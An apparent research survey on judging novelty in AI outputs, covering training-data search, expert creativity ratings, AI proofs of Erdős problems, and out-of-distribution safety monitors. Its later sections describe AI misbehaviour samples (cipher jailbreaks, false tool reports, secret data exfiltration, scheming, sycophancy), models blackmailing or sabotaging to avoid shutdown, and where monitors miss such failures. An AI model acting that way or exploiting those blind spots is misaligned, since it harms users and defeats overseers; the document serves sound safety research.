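All of these searches require access to the training data. Outsiders can search the Pile, Dolma or the SmolLM corpora, but not the data used to train most of the strongest models. A developer can search its own data, and doing so needn't be prohibitively expensive. At 7 bytes per token, an index of 15 trillion tokens would take up about 105 terabytes.

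Without the training data, researchers can only guess at what a model has already seen. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) used two recent models as a stand-in for the data. It took questions and answers from recorded speech and tested both models on the questions without showing them any documents. A recorded answer counted as effectively novel if it was correct, wasn't a transcription error, and had main content that neither model could supply. About 36% of the answers qualified. This measures what the two models failed to recall, which isn't quite the same as what was missing from their training data.

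Searching the training data would be a poor way to detect dangerous individual outputs. A monitor that flagged any answer containing an unseen run of 10 tokens would flag almost every long answer, since 93% of such runs in Pythia's text were new. Requiring a longer run wouldn't make the monitor detect danger. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a text can be no more novel in meaning than in wording, because repeating the words also repeats the meaning. But familiar wording doesn't limit an output's consequences, since even a standard deletion command can destroy the only copy of some records.

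The searches are more useful for judging what a test result shows. McCoy and colleagues argued that a well-formed sentence is good evidence that a model has learned grammar only if the model didn't copy it. The same reasoning applies to safety tests. If a model refuses a harmful request that is nearly identical to one in its safety-training data, it may have memorised the reply. Refusing a request with no close match in that data is better evidence that the model will refuse other harmful requests.

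A team can also compare an agent's work with what the agent did before, which doesn't require the training data. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) did this for agents working on machine-learning problems. It embedded each attempt's written plan together with the code the agent ran, then measured the distance to the nearest earlier attempt. It also tried measuring the distance to the average of all earlier attempts, but this can miss something new. If an agent has cleaned only very small and very large disks, for example, a medium disk is new to it but close to the average.

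Such a comparison could help a reviewer find the most similar past job and see how it turned out. But it covers only the plan and the code, so it can't distinguish deleting a folder that has a backup from deleting one that doesn't.

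## What expert readers and mathematicians count as new

A search of the training data can show whether a passage has appeared before, but not whether it contains a new idea. Researchers have asked experts in the subject to judge that. The experts often disagree with the results of a text search, and sometimes with one another.

### What professional writers noticed

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely. Half of the 100 passages in the main study came from stories in *The New Yorker*, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half from summaries of the same stories. The writers judged whether each of many selected expressions made sense on its own, fitted the passage, and was surprising or original. An expression counted as creative if a writer answered yes to all three. Including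 a small follow-up on GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the study collected 8,618 ratings of 2,783 expressions.

The researchers also gave each expression a novelty score, based on how improbable its word sequences were given the training data. Each increase of one standard deviation in this score nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But about 91% of the ratings in the top quarter for novelty were "not creative", partly because the writers rarely found anything original, doing so in only 7% of all ratings.

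Ordinary wording could also be creative. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity, and 8% were in the lowest quarter. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised for its emotional foreshadowing, a quality that readers can recognise only from the rest of the story.

Each standard deviation of extra novelty cut the odds that an expression fitted its passage by about 16% for OLMo and 38% for OLMo-2, the two open models, but made no difference for the human authors. The odds that a writer would call an expression creative were 41% to 50% lower for the open models than for people. They were about 49% lower for GPT-5 and 48% lower for Claude 4.1, but each of those models wrote only five passages, and newer models have since overtaken both.

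The writers agreed about which expressions were ordinary, but much less about which were novel. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from coin-tossing and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.78 on whether an expression was novel and 0.72 on whether it fitted. A score of 0.78 means that two writers gave the same answer about 89% of the time, but two people who each picked 7% of expressions at random would agree 87% of the time and score 0.74. The roughly 600 "novel" ratings were also spread over 589 expressions, so few expressions can have seemed novel to two writers.

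Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the expressions that the writers had marked. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the marked expressions and picks few others. GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 for novel expressions, while random choices scored 10. For expressions that didn't fit, it scored only about 14, while random choices scored 2. A model could help a reader find original phrases, but it would miss most of the expressions that don't fit.

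### Correct proofs and "open" problems

Mathematics has a much clearer standard of correctness. Proofs in a language such as Lean are precise enough for a small program to check every step. But *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check doesn't show whether the formal statement matches the intended problem or whether the result is new.

Many attempts to find new proofs with AI have used the problems of Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed hundreds of questions across his papers. Thomas Bloom's online database listed 685 of 1,105 as open in October 2025. Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" there means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. With GPT-5's help, they found published solutions to ten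 of the problems the database listed as open.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng and 23 co-authors, 2026) describes a larger Google DeepMind study, in which researchers ran Gemini on 700 problems marked as open, used AI to filter its answers, and had experts check those that remained. Of the 13 problems the study addressed, five had solutions that seemed new and eight already had solutions in the literature. Finding out whether a solution already existed was harder than checking that it was correct. Many technically correct solutions were worthless because they relied on a misreading of the problem or its notation. Such solutions may well be unprecedented, since nobody had asked the questions they answer.

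Most of the 13 problems needed a search for an existing solution rather than a new proof, and nobody knows how many of the other 687 also have forgotten solutions. It would therefore be a mistake to read the result as a success rate of 13 in 700. Some solutions are in unlikely places. Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

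### The search for precedents to problem 728

Problem 728 was the first Erdős problem that mathematicians accepted as fully solved by AI without human ideas. The problem is to determine how large the gap $a+b-n$ can be when $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, with $a$ and $b$ kept away from the extremes. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system turned it into a Lean proof. The proof shows that the gap can be approximately any chosen multiple of $\log n$ for infinitely many $n$.

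Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, explains the proof in ordinary mathematics. Setting $n=2m$, $b=m$ and $a=m+k$ turns the problem into finding $m$ and $k$ for which

$$\binom{m+k}{k} \ \text{divides} \ \binom{2m}{m}.$$

Kummer proved long ago that the number of times a prime $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ is the number of carries when you add $m$ to itself in base $p$. For example, adding 3 to itself in binary takes two carries, and $\binom{6}{3}=20$ is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof counts the numbers between $M$ and $2M$ that have too few carries for some small prime, or that are followed too closely by a multiple of an unusually high prime power. For large $M$ these don't fill the range, so a suitable $m$ exists.

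A forum member known as KoishiChan, who had often found precedents for problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one here and found none. The mathematician Carl Pomerance had used carries in a similar way in 2015, but for a fixed $k$ and a simpler divisor. When forum members asked Pomerance about the new proof, he replied that he should be able to get a similar result by adapting his own argument, using a lemma that also appears in the AI's proof. He then wrote up the adapted argument, and his results were very close to the AI's and slightly stronger in one respect.

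Whether the solution was new therefore depends on the feature map. The theorem seems to be new, but the method is close to a previously published one, whose author could extend it once asked.

The theorem's novelty is also provisional. Sothanaphan notes that nobody can rule out an earlier solution. A search can miss a paper that uses different notation, treats the result as a minor step, or exists only in print. If 60 of every 100 AI solutions to "open" problems have a precedent and a search finds 90% of those precedents, 46 solutions will appear new, but six of them (13%) will have a precedent. If the search finds only half of the precedents, 70 solutions will appear new, and 30 of them (43%) will have a precedent.

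Curated lists of open problems can also include problems that have already been solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems for testing AI, dropped one problem after a second review because its answer was already in the literature.

### Ten problems with unpublished solutions

The First Proof project tried to avoid this difficulty by using problems that mathematicians had recently solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten of these problems to four AI systems. Two or three specialists from a pool of 30 reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it, and they judged novelty and citations as well as correctness. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed only minor changes or none.

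The organisers had already dropped two candidate problems during preliminary tests. In one case a model immediately reduced the problem to a known result, and in the other an AI search found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The contributors, who specialise in these subjects, had missed both.

Problem 2 shows how an expert can recognise an old proof in a new setting. A Möbius band is a strip with its ends joined after a half twist. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth Möbius band made of paper must be more than $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper, which can't stretch, with triangles that get shorter along one edge and longer along the other two, and asked for a proof that $\sqrt{3}$ is still the limit. None of the theorems in the original article applied directly.

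Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating Schwartz's proof. Parts of their solutions followed the paper line by line and reused its labels B, T, D and H. Two didn't cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background. Abouzaid and colleagues say that reviewers would have flagged such a solution as plagiarism if a person had written it. Yet one of the solutions also contained a construction from six triangles that surprised the reviewers, so neither "new" nor "copied" describes the whole proof.

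Experts can also spot a connection that an AI system has missed. Problem 3 is to determine when a weighted average of independent yes-or-no events, each with probability $p$, has at least a $p$ chance of reaching $p$. One system proved that this holds for a family of values that the reviewers thought was new. But its main tool was a case of a well-known conjecture, written in a different form. Recognising this would have led the system to a published theorem that settles every $p$ up to $10^{-46}$, which the contributors had used to solve their problem.

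For problem 5, on a random process with a very irregular force, one system found a correct proof that differed from the contributors' own and impressed the reviewers. But experts can disagree about how much insight a solution needs. Problem 1's contributors took several days to find their example, while one reviewer thought that someone who knew certain earlier papers well could find one in a few hours.

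### How a Lean-based checker decides

Searching for precedents takes so long that people have tried to automate it. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) describes AViD, a program that translates a paper's theorems into Lean and then runs a series of tests on each one.

1. It tries six of Lean's automatic proof methods for 10 to 30 seconds each. If any of them works, the theorem is trivial.
2. It searches Mathlib, Lean's main library of checked mathematics. If the theorem is there, AViD compares the two proofs to see whether the new one takes a different route.
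3. If the theorem isn't in Mathlib, AViD searches two indexes containing about 17 million statements from papers and books, and discards anything published later than the paper it is checking. A language model then compares what remains with the theorem.
4. An equivalent statement means the theorem is known. A more general or more specific one sends it to a person. If there is neither, the program reports a new theorem.

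Checking Mathlib alone would be a poor test of novelty. Mathlib leaves out many trivial facts, such as that the sum of four even numbers is even, and most published mathematics isn't in it yet, so a theorem's absence is weak evidence that it is new. An output can also contain a new proof of a theorem that is already in Mathlib.

To compare proofs, AViD takes the sets of earlier results that they use, $A$ and $B$, and calculates

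$$d = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two different proofs that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational shared 5 of 18 results, giving a distance of 0.72, above the program's cut-off of 0.5. But the Lean versions of Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes both became a call to the same Mathlib theorem. Their distance was exactly 0.5, so the program would have treated them as the same idea.

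Porto tested the program on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because someone else had already proved the result. It missed the earlier work in all four cases where the translation into Lean was faithful. Most of the earlier results were old, and one dated from about 1928. Porto also searched both indexes by name for 12 known precedents and found none of them, a gap that a better comparison step cannot fix.

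Translation into Lean also caused errors. Lean accepted the translations of all seven papers, but three had lost or changed something, such as half of an "if and only if" statement. An early version of the program also flagged a 2012 paper as a duplicate of one from 2018, and sometimes matched a paper with itself.

### Judging AI research ideas

AI systems that propose research often include a check that discards unoriginal ideas. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these checks and one of their own, ClaimNov. They rewrote 95 recent machine learning papers as research proposals, with four increasing levels of disguise. At most 2% of the six-word runs in a disguised proposal could come from the original paper, so nearly all its longer phrases were new even though its idea came from the paper.

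Each check compared a proposal with a small collection of papers. The check should reject the proposal if the collection contained the original, and accept it if the researchers had removed the original. The researchers also used 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent from earlier papers but later published by people, at least in part.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected without the original | Later-published ideas rejected |
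|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

ResearchAgent's check caught most of the disguised papers, but only because it rejected almost everything. ScholarEval's check, at the cut-off the researchers chose for it, accepted almost everything and so missed most of them. Only CoI-Agent and ClaimNov could reliably tell a disguised paper from a new idea.

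ClaimNov splits a proposal into a few claims, finds similar claims in earlier papers, and rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A language model then uses these comparisons to judge the proposal as a whole. When the researchers gave the model only the most similar abstracts instead, it rejected 11.8% of the ideas that were later published. Most good research combines old parts with new ones, and when the researchers made the program reject any proposal with a known central claim, it caught every disguised paper but also rejected 57% of the ideas that were later published.

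The test was easier than real work in that the checks searched collections of 20 to 400 papers that already contained the right answer, whereas Porto's program failed because the right answer was missing. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also disguised the papers, generated the ideas and acted as the judge in nearly all the checks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results.

### Sending only new outputs to a reviewer

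A company might hope to save effort by having people review only the new outputs of its AI systems. It would then need a way to identify new outputs that takes less effort than asking an expert. A text search would send reviewers many harmless outputs, because unusual wording is common. A model that compares claims would do better where it has a good record of earlier cases, but the people who compile that record have to know what belongs in it.

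Asking experts about every output would be very expensive. The writers in the fiction study earned about $100 for reading ten passages of roughly 400 words each, so reading a thousand such passages a day would cost about $10,000, even with one reader per passage. The gap between producing outputs and judging them is wider in mathematics. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted all ten First Proof problems for $117, while grading the four systems took 30 specialists. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quoted Abouzaid as saying that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

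Expert review is useful where context matters or where an old idea has taken a new form. On the server from earlier examples, an experienced administrator might recognise the agent's "new" storage method as an old technique from another system, and know how it tends to fail. But one expert's opinion that something is ordinary is weak evidence, because two writers seldom picked out the same expression. An expert who reads only a deletion command also can't tell whether the folder has a backup.

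Sometimes a reviewer can't follow the work. GPT-5.2 Pro's argument for problem 728 was informal, but the finished proof was Lean code. Sothanaphan, with a good deal of help from ChatGPT, rewrote it so that mathematicians could easily read it and compare it with Pomerance's work. Until someone has done that, a reviewer can't say whether the ideas are new. A sensible rule would treat a proof that nobody understands with caution, even if a search has found something similar.

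A worse problem with the rule is that familiar-looking outputs can also be wrong. The fourth system in problem 2 relied on Schwartz's published theorem, which doesn't apply when the triangles can stretch, and the reviewers rejected its proof. In problem 3, another system presented two key steps as known results, but the papers it cited don't seem to contain them, and one of the steps was false. A filter that let through anything resembling published work could have passed both. Reviewers would be more likely to catch such errors if they saw the closest earlier case beside each output, with the differences marked. For the folder, they would see a record of past deletions and a note that this time there is no backup.

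## Experiments on detectors and on how training carries over

A program that chooses which outputs a reviewer sees would have to identify which novelty matters. Researchers faced this problem years ago when they tried to make learning agents curious.

### The noisy television

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. If rewards are rare, the agent may never find one, so researchers sometimes add a reward for novelty. Commonly, the agent predicts what it will see next and is rewarded for its errors, which should be largest in places it hasn't explored. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known flaw in this method. An agent facing a television that shows white noise can never predict the next picture, so it can collect rewards indefinitely by staring at the screen.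 Like almost every long text, almost every picture of white noise is unprecedented.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) separates the causes of prediction error. Error is high where the agent has seen few similar cases, which is the novelty researchers want to reward. It is also high where the outcome is random, as with a coin flip, or where the agent's model lacks information or hasn't learned well.

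To fix this, Pathak and colleagues changed the feature map. They wanted features that covered whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car with another driver, but ignored everything else, such as leaves blowing in the wind. They trained a network to infer from two successive views which action the agent had taken in between. White noise doesn't help with that task, so nothing in the training leads the network to represent it. The agent then earned rewards only for errors in predicting these features.

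They tested this in a maze from the video game *Doom*, with white noise covering 40% of the agent's view. The agent with the learned features got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that this feature map may still omit important parts of the environment that the agent can't immediately affect. On the server from earlier examples, a backup might fail overnight. The agent's actions didn't cause the failure, so a network trained to guess those actions could ignore it, even though the failure makes the next deletion irreversible.

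The map can also keep too much information. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how researchers gave the agent a remote control for the television. The agent could then cause the unpredictable pictures itself, so the remedy no longer protected it. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) proposed a way to separate noise from novelty even when the agent causes the noise. An agent on a server can always cause noise too, for example by creating a file with a random name.

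### A benchmark with a known training set

Many companies check a language model's conversations with a *guard model*, a second model trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a conversation is unsafe. It may miss a failure unlike those examples. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether OOD detectors can catch the failures a guard model misses. Its benchmark is called MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

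The researchers trained their own monitors on 85,164 labelled conversations, deliberately leaving out certain known failures, and then tested the monitors on seven sets of those failures. They couldn't use existing guard models because developers have already trained those on vast safety datasets. Finding several kinds of failure that were new to such a model would be a research project in itself, and developers would probably train their next models on those failures.

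| Failure set | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | The user asks in a simple cipher how to sabotage an airliner's navigation, and the assistant goes along with the request |
| False reports about tools | 1,458 | A command to create a playlist returns an error, but the assistant says the playlist is ready |
| Hidden tool use | 1,488 | While checking whether 17 is prime, the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone |
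| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes a database command that an attacker could hijack |
| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant privately plans to endanger an angry driver, then suggests a walk on the road's shoulder |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | A user claims to have murdered 13 people, and the assistant praises the user's boldness |
| Controlling | 1,499 | The assistant coaches the user to lie and make a scene in a shop |

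The researchers checked the separation by having a language model look for each failure in samples of the data. It found controlling behaviour in 7.8% of the guard's training conversations, jailbreaks in 2.9% and each of the other failures in at most 1.4%. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model. The failures may well occur in the pretraining data, but they argue that models learn what is acceptable mostly during later training.

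### Two ways to score unfamiliarity

The *perplexity detector* is a language model that the researchers trained further on both the user's and the assistant's words in the safe conversations. It scores a new conversation by its average perplexity per token.

The *Mahalanobis detector* uses the guard model's *activations*, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads a text. The researchers took the activations from the guard's last layer at the final token of each safe conversation, and fitted a bell curve in many dimensions to them. If $\mu$ is the average of those activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together, a conversation with activations $z$ gets the score

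$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}.$$

This distance takes account of features that usually rise and fall together. Suppose one feature measures the length of the question and another the length of the answer, both in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.9. A conversation where both are one standard deviation above average has a distance of about 1.0. If the question is one standard deviation shorter than average and the answer one standard deviation longer, the distance is about 4.5, because the combination is unusual even though neither length is unusual on its own.

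Dividing by the covariance corrects for a simple stretch of one axis, but the score still depends on the representation, as Le Lan and Dinh's proof would suggest. The combined monitor caught 44.8% of unsafe conversations on average when it used the guard's activations at the final token, but between 39.3% and 40.6% when the researchers pooled the activations over all tokens or took them from a model without guard training. They seem to have kept the version that did best on the benchmark, so 44.8% may be slightly optimistic.

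Each combined monitor multiplies a detector's score by a weight and adds it to the guard's score. The researchers chose the largest weight that didn't make the monitor worse at catching ordinary unsafe conversations, without using the seven failure sets. They set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations triggered an alarm.

### What the detectors caught

The monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, caught these shares of unsafe conversations.

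| | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False reports about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
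| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages also include ordinary unsafe conversations, and every version caught about 91% of those. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, adding both detectors raised the average from 31.3% to 39.2%. The gain came from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour. The monitors missed nearly all the insecure code and false reports about tools.

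Feng and colleagues attribute the perplexity detector's failures to averaging. Suppose an ordinary conversation has 200 tokens with 2 bits of surprise each. If lavish flattery raises 100 of the tokens to 4 bits, the average rises to 3 bits, which is easy to notice. If a false report raises only four tokens to 10 bits, the average rises to just 2.16 bits. In the playlist example, the dishonest reply is also worded exactly as an honest one would be after a successful command. It is false because the command failed, as the error message just before it shows.

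For the Mahalanobis detector, the researchers plotted activations from the largest model they used, Qwen2.5 32B. Activations from familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line, and the detector improved the guard least on these, relative to what the guard had caught alone. The researchers think the activations collapse distinctions the model didn't need in training. A guard that only has to label conversations safe or unsafe doesn't need to represent *how* a conversation is unsafe. Tool use and insecure code lay farther from the line and had the largest relative gains, but the guard alone had caught almost none of these conversations.

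The results on code are hard to explain by surface novelty alone. The researchers included insecure code because it was so unlike the guard's training conversations, yet the detectors still missed it. This may be partly because code is often very predictable from one token to the next. A dangerous database command can also differ from a safe one by only a few characters, and the harm depends on whether an attacker can reach the program.

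The researchers also tried a guard made of five separately trained models, hoping the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. They hardly disagreed, and the group caught 37.1% on average, slightly less than a single guard. This supports Cohen and colleagues' doubts about using a group of trained models to decide when an imitator should ask for help.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

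To measure false alarms, the researchers translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The translations kept roughly the same meaning, so a monitor for harm should have treated them like the English originals.

| Monitor | Average caught | Safe Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
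| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis version flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation and missed more than 97% of the false reports about tools. Its features changed much more when the language changed than when a true statement became a false one. At these rates, if 200 of every 10,000 safe conversations were in Swahili, those 200 would cause about 197 false alarms and the other 9,800 would cause 98.

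Just 20 Swahili examples fixed most of this, and the formula shows how so few could make a difference. Suppose the detector learned from 40,000 safe conversations and Swahili moves the activations a long way in one direction. Once 20 of those conversations are in Swahili, the bell curve becomes wider in that direction. The shift can then add no more than about $\sqrt{40{,}000/20} \approx 45$ to the distance, however large it is. Typical distances in the study were between 50 and 100.

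Widening the curve makes Swahili conversations count as familiar whatever their topic. The monitor still caught as many of the English failures as before, but the benchmark has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the experiment can't show whether the monitor would now miss those. The benchmark also has no set of honest replies after a failed command, so the results can't show whether a detector that flags a false report is responding to the lie or just to the error message.

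A different kind of detector caused far fewer false alarms. The researchers asked an instruction-trained model how certain it was that each conversation met a list of principles, and added this score to the guard's. The combination caught 41.2% on average and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. The uncertainty score alone caught nothing with three of the six models they tested.

### The case for using detectors anyway

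Feng and colleagues still recommend detectors. Developers will never foresee every failure, and once they have checked that a kind of flagged conversation is harmless, they can add examples of it to the training data, as with Swahili. They also think catching a catastrophic failure may justify some extra false alarms.

Adding detectors can also take less compute than using a bigger guard. With both detectors, a monitor built on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) caught 36.7% on average, while a guard with 32 billion parameters caught 36.0% alone. But the benefit varied a lot between models. For Gemma 2 27B, adding both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The researchers suspect they trained this model badly, because they used the same settings for every size. With Gemma 2 9B, the benefit shrank to between 1 and 2.5 percentage points when they allowed false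 alarms on only 0.5% of ordinary safe conversations.

These results support using a detector as a second opinion, but its failure to flag anything is weak evidence of safety. An agent that falsely reports a successful backup would probably pass this kind of monitor. Comparing the report with the server's record of the backup would catch the lie, because the record shows whether the backup succeeded.

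### Which failures teach a guard about others

A developer could train the guard on more kinds of failure instead of adding a detector. Feng and colleagues tried this with the Gemma 2 9B guard. After training on hidden tool use, it caught 28.4% of the false reports about tools, up from 0.6%. The two failures have a similar format and both involve deception, so the result doesn't show which similarity made the training carry over.

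The researchers also tested whether variety itself helps, beyond the overlap between similar sets. For each failure, they compared one guard trained on all six other sets with six guards each trained on one of those sets. They counted a conversation as caught by the six guards if any of them flagged it.

| | Six separate guards | One guard trained on all six sets |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
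| Hidden tool use | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Training on a variety of failures clearly helped with detecting scheming and hidden tool use. It helped even though the comparison gave the separate guards an advantage, because six guards with a 1% false alarm rate each can together raise false alarms on up to 6% of safe conversations. But a guard trained on six other kinds of failure still missed 98% of the insecure code. So the number of kinds of failure in the training data is a poor guide to whether a guard will recognise a new one.

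### Advice that looked nothing like the test

A model's behaviour can carry over between situations that look very different. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model working as an agent with access to a company's email learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. The researchers measured how often a model used blackmail in this test, and how often it sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in two similar tests.

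Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave in stories. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong.

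The obvious fix was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI agent behaved well. The researchers compared this with training on advice chats, in which the assistant helps a user think through a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule for a reasonable goal. In these chats the assistant uses no tools and isn't under threat.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misbehaviour on the three tests |
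|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better in a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour, where training on similar dilemmas brought no improvement. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such dilemmas.

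A feature map based on plot and format would have ranked the similar dilemmas as the closest training data, and so the best preparation. The advice shared little with the tests except the considerations involved, such as whether a good goal justifies deceiving people. Those considerations had to appear in the replies. Claude drafted each reply in the advice data, then rewrote it to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, although the users' dilemmas were of the same kind.

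Similarly, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

Format also mattered. The researchers added descriptions of tools the task didn't require to ordinary safety chats, and made the opening instructions more varied. When training included some of these chats, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster. A safety team therefore can't ignore a feature just because it is morally irrelevant.

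In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples adopted different values if the earlier documents differed. The distance between a new situation and the examples can't predict this difference, because that distance is the same whichever documents a model saw.

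Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to know exactly why their methods work. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's older and smaller models, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't try. The results give stronger evidence that the similarity between training data and a test is a poor guide to what training will achieve, and weaker evidence that reasons are always the feature that carries over.

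### Small changes that break correct answers

A tiny change can also make behaviour that looked reliable fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly four times each.

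On single tries, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the families. All five got every family right at least once, so they had the ability.

Some of the fall occurs because sixteen correct answers are harder to get than one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single questions correctly. If its errors were random, it would pass about 70% of the families. If it always failed the same few questions, scattered among the families, it would pass about 91.5%. If it always failed whole families together, it would pass 97.8%. It passed 92.4%, which is close to what we would expect if the model consistently failed particular versions of a question but could answer closely related ones, though a mixture of the other patterns could give the same figure.

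The exam measures competence, and safe behaviour might vary more or less than competence does. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception. The researchers also chose original questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

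*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes stability when the same prompt is repeated from stability when irrelevant details change. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the two, using text questions and four older or smaller models. Each model answered about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, changing the wording altered whether the answer was correct more often than repeating the same wording did. On a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different.

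Asking the agent on the server the same question a hundred times would therefore be a poor test of whether it refuses to delete irreplaceable records. A better test would vary the folder names and the wording of the request, and include cases where the agent only advises an administrator.

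## Incidents with AI agents and what was new in them

Agents now work on live systems, where their mistakes affect people. After an accident, investigators want to know whether a monitor could have detected that something unusual was happening. That depends on how the monitor represents the agent's trajectory.

### Six ways to describe a trajectory

A trajectory can run to thousands of steps, so any monitor has to summarise it. The table shows six ways to summarise the trajectory of the agent that deletes the only copy of some records, and when a monitor could first have the information for each.

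| Description | What the monitor would record | When it could know |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | A standard delete command | Before the command runs |
| Sequence of tool calls | The agent lists folders, deletes one and reports success, without looking for a backup | Before the command runs |
| Resources and permissions | The agent uses an administrator's account to change the records folder | Before the command runs |
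| Start and end state | One folder fewer and more free space | Afterwards, or beforehand on a copy of the server |
| People affected and scale | Everyone who needs those records | Perhaps weeks later |
| Reversibility | No copy to restore from | Before the command runs, if someone checks for a backup |

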